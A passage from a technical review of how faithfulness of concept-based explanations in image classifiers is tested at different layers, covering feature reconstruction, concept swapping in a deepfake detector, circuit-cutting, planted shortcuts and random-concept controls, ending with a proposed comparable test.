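| Block 3, third unit | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.53 |
| Block 4, third unit | 0.51 | – | 0.48 |

The features rebuilt by the sparse autoencoder were better than zeros only in block 4, whereas k-means rebuilt the block 1 features most easily. So the effect of depth depends heavily on the method, and a different autoencoder might have given TraNCE a different curve. The comparison isn't exact, because Kim, Han and Kwak used eight concepts per channel, or 2,048 in block 1, while TraNCE used at most 32.

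A third possibility is that the scores are not comparable across depths. An error in block 2 passes through two more blocks, which may enlarge or shrink it before it reaches the output. One could check this by adding random noise, equal in size to the reconstruction error, to the features at each layer. If the noise lowered Faith as much as the concepts did, the drop would reflect the layer's sensitivity rather than the quality of its concepts. Akpudo and colleagues added noise to the images, but not to the features.

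The published results can't separate these three explanations. They are therefore only weak evidence that lower-layer concepts are less faithful.

### Rebuilding the features and running the remaining layers

TraNCE's basic procedure works at any depth. A tester rewrites a layer's features as concepts, rebuilds the features from those concepts, and runs them through the network's later layers to compute the output. No step has to be linear, and the procedure preserves interactions such as the one between brown and streaks.

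Comparing the outputs is essential, because features can look well rebuilt and still give a different answer. Bhusal and colleagues took pictures that a ResNet-34 had classified with 100% accuracy and rebuilt their late features from CRAFT's concepts. For the class "train", accuracy fell to 40%. Their own method, FACE, kept it at 100%, because it penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and rebuilt predictions while it searches for concepts. They use a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to show what this achieves:

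sum of absolute differences in probability ≤ √(2 × KL divergence).

With a divergence of 0.02, the probabilities differ by at most 0.2 in total. The inequality concerns only the outputs, so it holds for rebuilding at any layer. It guarantees that the predictions agree, but the network may still use different concepts.

A trivial explanation also passes this test. If every channel counts as a concept, the rebuilt features match the originals perfectly at every layer, but the user learns nothing. The test is therefore informative only when the number of concepts is limited.

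The test also doesn't use the importance values that people see, as Kumar and Ahuja showed by using random importances at the last layer. This may partly explain why CRAFT scored between 98.7% and 99.3% on Faith for four classes but did badly on SURF. At an intermediate layer, swapping the importances of "brown" and "sky" would not change the result.

### Swapping concept values between pictures

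A stronger test changes the concepts and checks whether the prediction changes as expected. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) did this with an Xception network that detects deepfakes (manipulated pictures of faces). They described the features at its 12th block with 16 concepts. Each concept has one direction for measuring its strength in the features and another for changing that strength.

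The reading and writing directions differ when concepts overlap. Suppose again that "fur" is (1, 0), "ears" is (0.6, 0.8), and a picture with one unit of each has features (1.6, 0.8). Reading fur with the direction (1, −0.75) gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, the correct amount, and gives 0 for ears alone. Subtracting one unit of the writing direction (1, 0) then leaves only the ears. If both directions are correct, this largely answers the objection that a concept can't be deleted cleanly. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which introduced the method, checks the pairs by altering pictures to increase a concept's reading, then comparing the direction the features move with the writing direction.

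For each pair of pictures, Vanian and colleagues kept the neutral part of the source picture's features, where every concept is at its detection threshold. They then added the target picture's concept values and ran the remaining layers. The resulting prediction matched the one for the target picture in 87.34% of cases. In another experiment, adding or removing selected concepts corrected the prediction for misclassified pictures in 99.8% of cases.

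Swapping has an advantage over deletion because each inserted value comes from an actual picture, although the combination may still be unusual. It also works at any layer. But the 87.34% success rate is less impressive than it looks. About 78% of the test pictures are fake, so the correct labels of two random pictures already agree about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). If the pairs were random and the detector accurate, the success rate for pairs with different predictions could be as low as 63%. Reporting the rate for only those pairs would be more informative.

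The swap may also replace too much. Vanian and colleagues use 16 concepts, and they found that about 25 dimensions capture over 90% of the variation at this layer. If there were as many independent concepts as dimensions, the neutral part would be the same for every picture and the swap would copy the target's features, so even random directions would succeed every time. Repeating the experiment with 16 random directions would show how much of the 87.34% depends on having found the right concepts.

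The 99.8% result shows that the concepts give an experimenter a great deal of control over the prediction, but not that they caused the original mistakes, since a large enough change in a suitable direction can reverse many decisions. Vanian and colleagues also chose the number of concepts partly by these two scores, which inflates both slightly. They tested only one layer, so the study doesn't show how such scores change with depth.

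### Cutting links between layers

To show that an early concept helps produce a later one, a tester has to interrupt the connection between them. Kowal and colleagues instead used correlation to check the links in their Visual Concept Connectome. In a VGG16 and a vision transformer, concepts with stronger paths to a class tended to come from image regions that gave that class a higher logit. This supports the link scores as a whole, but an individual link could fit the pattern even if the earlier concept did not help produce the later one.

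Kim, Han and Kwak came closer to a direct test. In a ResNet50, they deleted early concepts in order of their estimated influence on a later concept, then measured how closely the later features still aligned with that concept's direction. They repeated this for neighbouring pairs among six layers and averaged the results over 100 ImageNet pictures. Alignment fell fastest when they ranked the concepts by integrated gradients, compared with the other measures of influence they tried. When they inserted concepts one by one, alignment sometimes rose above its normal level because some early concepts suppress the later one.

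This is good evidence that integrated gradients ranks the links better than the alternatives. But the test measures only direction, so a later concept could lose half its strength without any change in the score. The test also measures effects only on the later concept, so it doesn't show whether the link affects the class.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, mute channels to find the links between them. They link two channels in neighbouring layers if muting one weakens the other and many of the same pictures strongly activate both. In a ResNet50, one circuit leads from broad blue tones to blue scales and then to decorative blue patterns. Muting shows that one channel depends on another, but not how much their link affects the class's logit. To measure this, a tester could cut the links in a circuit and compare the fall in the logit with the fall after cutting the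 same number of random links.

The requirement that both channels respond to the same pictures favours links in which the concept barely changes, such as from "blue" to "blue scales". It could easily exclude a link from "curve" to "wheel", because most things with strong curves aren't wheels. Since Kwon and colleagues mute one channel at a time, they can also miss a link if another channel provides the same information.

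The result of such a test also depends on what value replaces a cut signal. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska and colleagues (2026) study vision transformers and replace cut signals with values from an altered picture instead of zeros. To make that picture, they erase the object from the original and fill the gap with plausible background. They then run the network with values from the original picture on the links in the circuit and values from the altered picture on all other links. If the prediction stays the same, the circuit was enough to produce it. Their circuits connect components such as attention heads, so someone still has to find out what each component represents.

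*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the result also depends on which links the tester cuts. Suppose a circuit contains a link from "brown" to "fur" but not from "brown" to "soil". A strict test cuts the link to "soil". A permissive test keeps it, along with every other outgoing link of "brown", because one of those links belongs to the circuit. The permissive test can make an incomplete circuit look accurate, so results from the two tests are not comparable.

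### Planting a shortcut at a known depth

Researchers can check an explanation against a known correct answer by planting a shortcut in the images. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) adds a white patch to pictures of handwritten Japanese characters, in a particular place for each class. The patch is so simple that the network needs only one layer to detect it. An accurate explanation of that layer should therefore include the patch.

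Assigning a shortcut to one layer is much harder, because its effect can spread over many blocks, as it did for the digit Tsoy and Konstantinov planted. So an explanation that shows the digit in block 3 isn't necessarily wrong.

Someone designing test images can set the earliest depth at which a pattern can appear. For example, each image could contain two coloured marks 150 pixels apart, each red or blue, with the class depending only on whether the colours match. One mark alone gives no information about the class. At the end of block 2 of a ResNet50, a position has a receptive field of about 99 pixels, so it can't depend on both marks. An accurate explanation of block 2 could therefore list a red mark and a blue mark, but not whether two marks match, which could first appear in block 3.

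No published study of image classifiers appears to have tested concept explanations in this way. The experiments with coloured tags and patches come closest, but those cues were visible from the first layer on.

### Repeating the test with random concepts

If random concepts score as well as the real ones, a test doesn't measure what it should. Kumar and Ahuja applied this check at the last layer, and Kowal and colleagues used random directions as a comparison when they suppressed concepts at four depths. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter control. It compares the top concepts with an equal number of random ones that also contributed positively to the prediction, so the control isn't full of irrelevant concepts.

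Comparisons with random autoencoders matter because training may add less than people assume. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained and random autoencoders on layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP's image encoder. Some trained units at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and trained units did not always differ sharply from random ones. The comparison was made by eye on rarely active units, so it is only suggestive.

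The same paper reports results for a language model. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder explained only 43% of the variance in the features, against 85% for a fully trained one. Yet it scored 0.67 against 0.72 at predicting a label from a single unit, so this second test alone would barely show that the decoder had not been trained.

Random directions are also a weaker control in wider layers. The typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is 1/√D, where D is the number of channels, which gives 0.063 for the 256 channels of block 1 and 0.022 for the 2,048 channels of block 4. A random shift in block 4 is therefore less likely to move the features in a direction that matters. Real concepts could beat random directions by more in block 4 even if they were no better than the concepts in block 1. Taking the random directions from differences between the features of real images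 would reduce this problem.

### Clear concepts and used concepts

Several popular scores don't test whether the network uses a concept. Consistency measures, such as the C² score for FaCT, are high when a concept responds to similar things in different pictures. Purity is high when a concept responds to only one thing. Human agreement is high when people give the concept the same name. A unit in block 2 that responds only to blue could score perfectly on all three, even if every later layer gave it a weight of zero. A unit that responds to both wheels and grass would score badly on all three, but it might determine the predicted class.

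The examples in the table come from the deepfake detector. The third column covers fakes made with DeepFakes, a common method, and the last column gives a sensitivity score for how strongly a concept favours the answer "real".

| Concept | Active in real faces | Active in DeepFakes | Sensitivity for "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real nose and mouth | 89.5% | 2.8% | 0.99 |
| Real mouth | 89.4% | 6.7% | 0.09 |
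| Background | 100% | 100% | −0.13 |
| Unnamed | 0% | 0% | 0.98 |

The first two concepts separate real faces from these fakes about equally well, but the detector's output is sensitive to only one of them. The unnamed concept has a high sensitivity score even though it never appeared in a test picture and so can't have influenced any of those decisions. A sensitivity score therefore measures how a concept would affect the output if it were present, rather than how much it contributed to an actual decision.

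An experiment that edits the image can show what a unit responds to without showing whether the classifier uses that unit. *LINE* (2026), a method for naming units, uses an image generator to remove a volcano or a steam train from a picture while leaving the rest of the scene. The units with those names, taken from the averaged features of a ResNet50, then show almost no activation, which is convincing evidence for the names. Geng and colleagues, who blur parts of a picture in their own work, caution that the blur is itself unusual, so a unit may respond to the blur and not to the loss of what it covered.

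### What a comparable test would need

To compare block 2 with block 4, a tester should measure both at the same place, the probabilities of all the classes, after the network's own remaining layers have run. The result should also allow for how sensitive each layer is. One way is to compare the concepts with random ones that change the features by the same amount:

score = 1 − (output error with the concepts ÷ output error with random concepts).

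If the errors are 0.30 and 0.60 at block 2 and 0.10 and 0.20 at block 4, both layers score 0.5. The raw errors at block 2 are three times as large as those at block 4, but the concepts at both layers are equally good relative to chance.

Both explanations should contain the same number of concepts per picture, because 500 early concepts can easily score higher than 10 late ones without being more useful. The tester should choose that number and all other settings using pictures that are not in the test.

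The test also has to use everything in the explanation, including the importance values. The tester could use the explanation to predict the output after replacing the value of one concept, then another, then both, with values from real pictures. If the network needs both brown and streaks, a list that gives each an importance of 0.5 would fail when the tester removed one of them, while a statement that the network needs both would pass. This requirement doesn't favour any particular way of dividing up the output, so it can apply at both linear and non-linear layers.

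Separate edits to the pictures should confirm that each concept responds to what its name suggests. Finally, the procedure should give the right result on networks built to check it, such as one trained on the two coloured marks. If an explanation of that network lists "matching colours" as a concept at a single position in block 2 and still gets a high score, the test is flawed.
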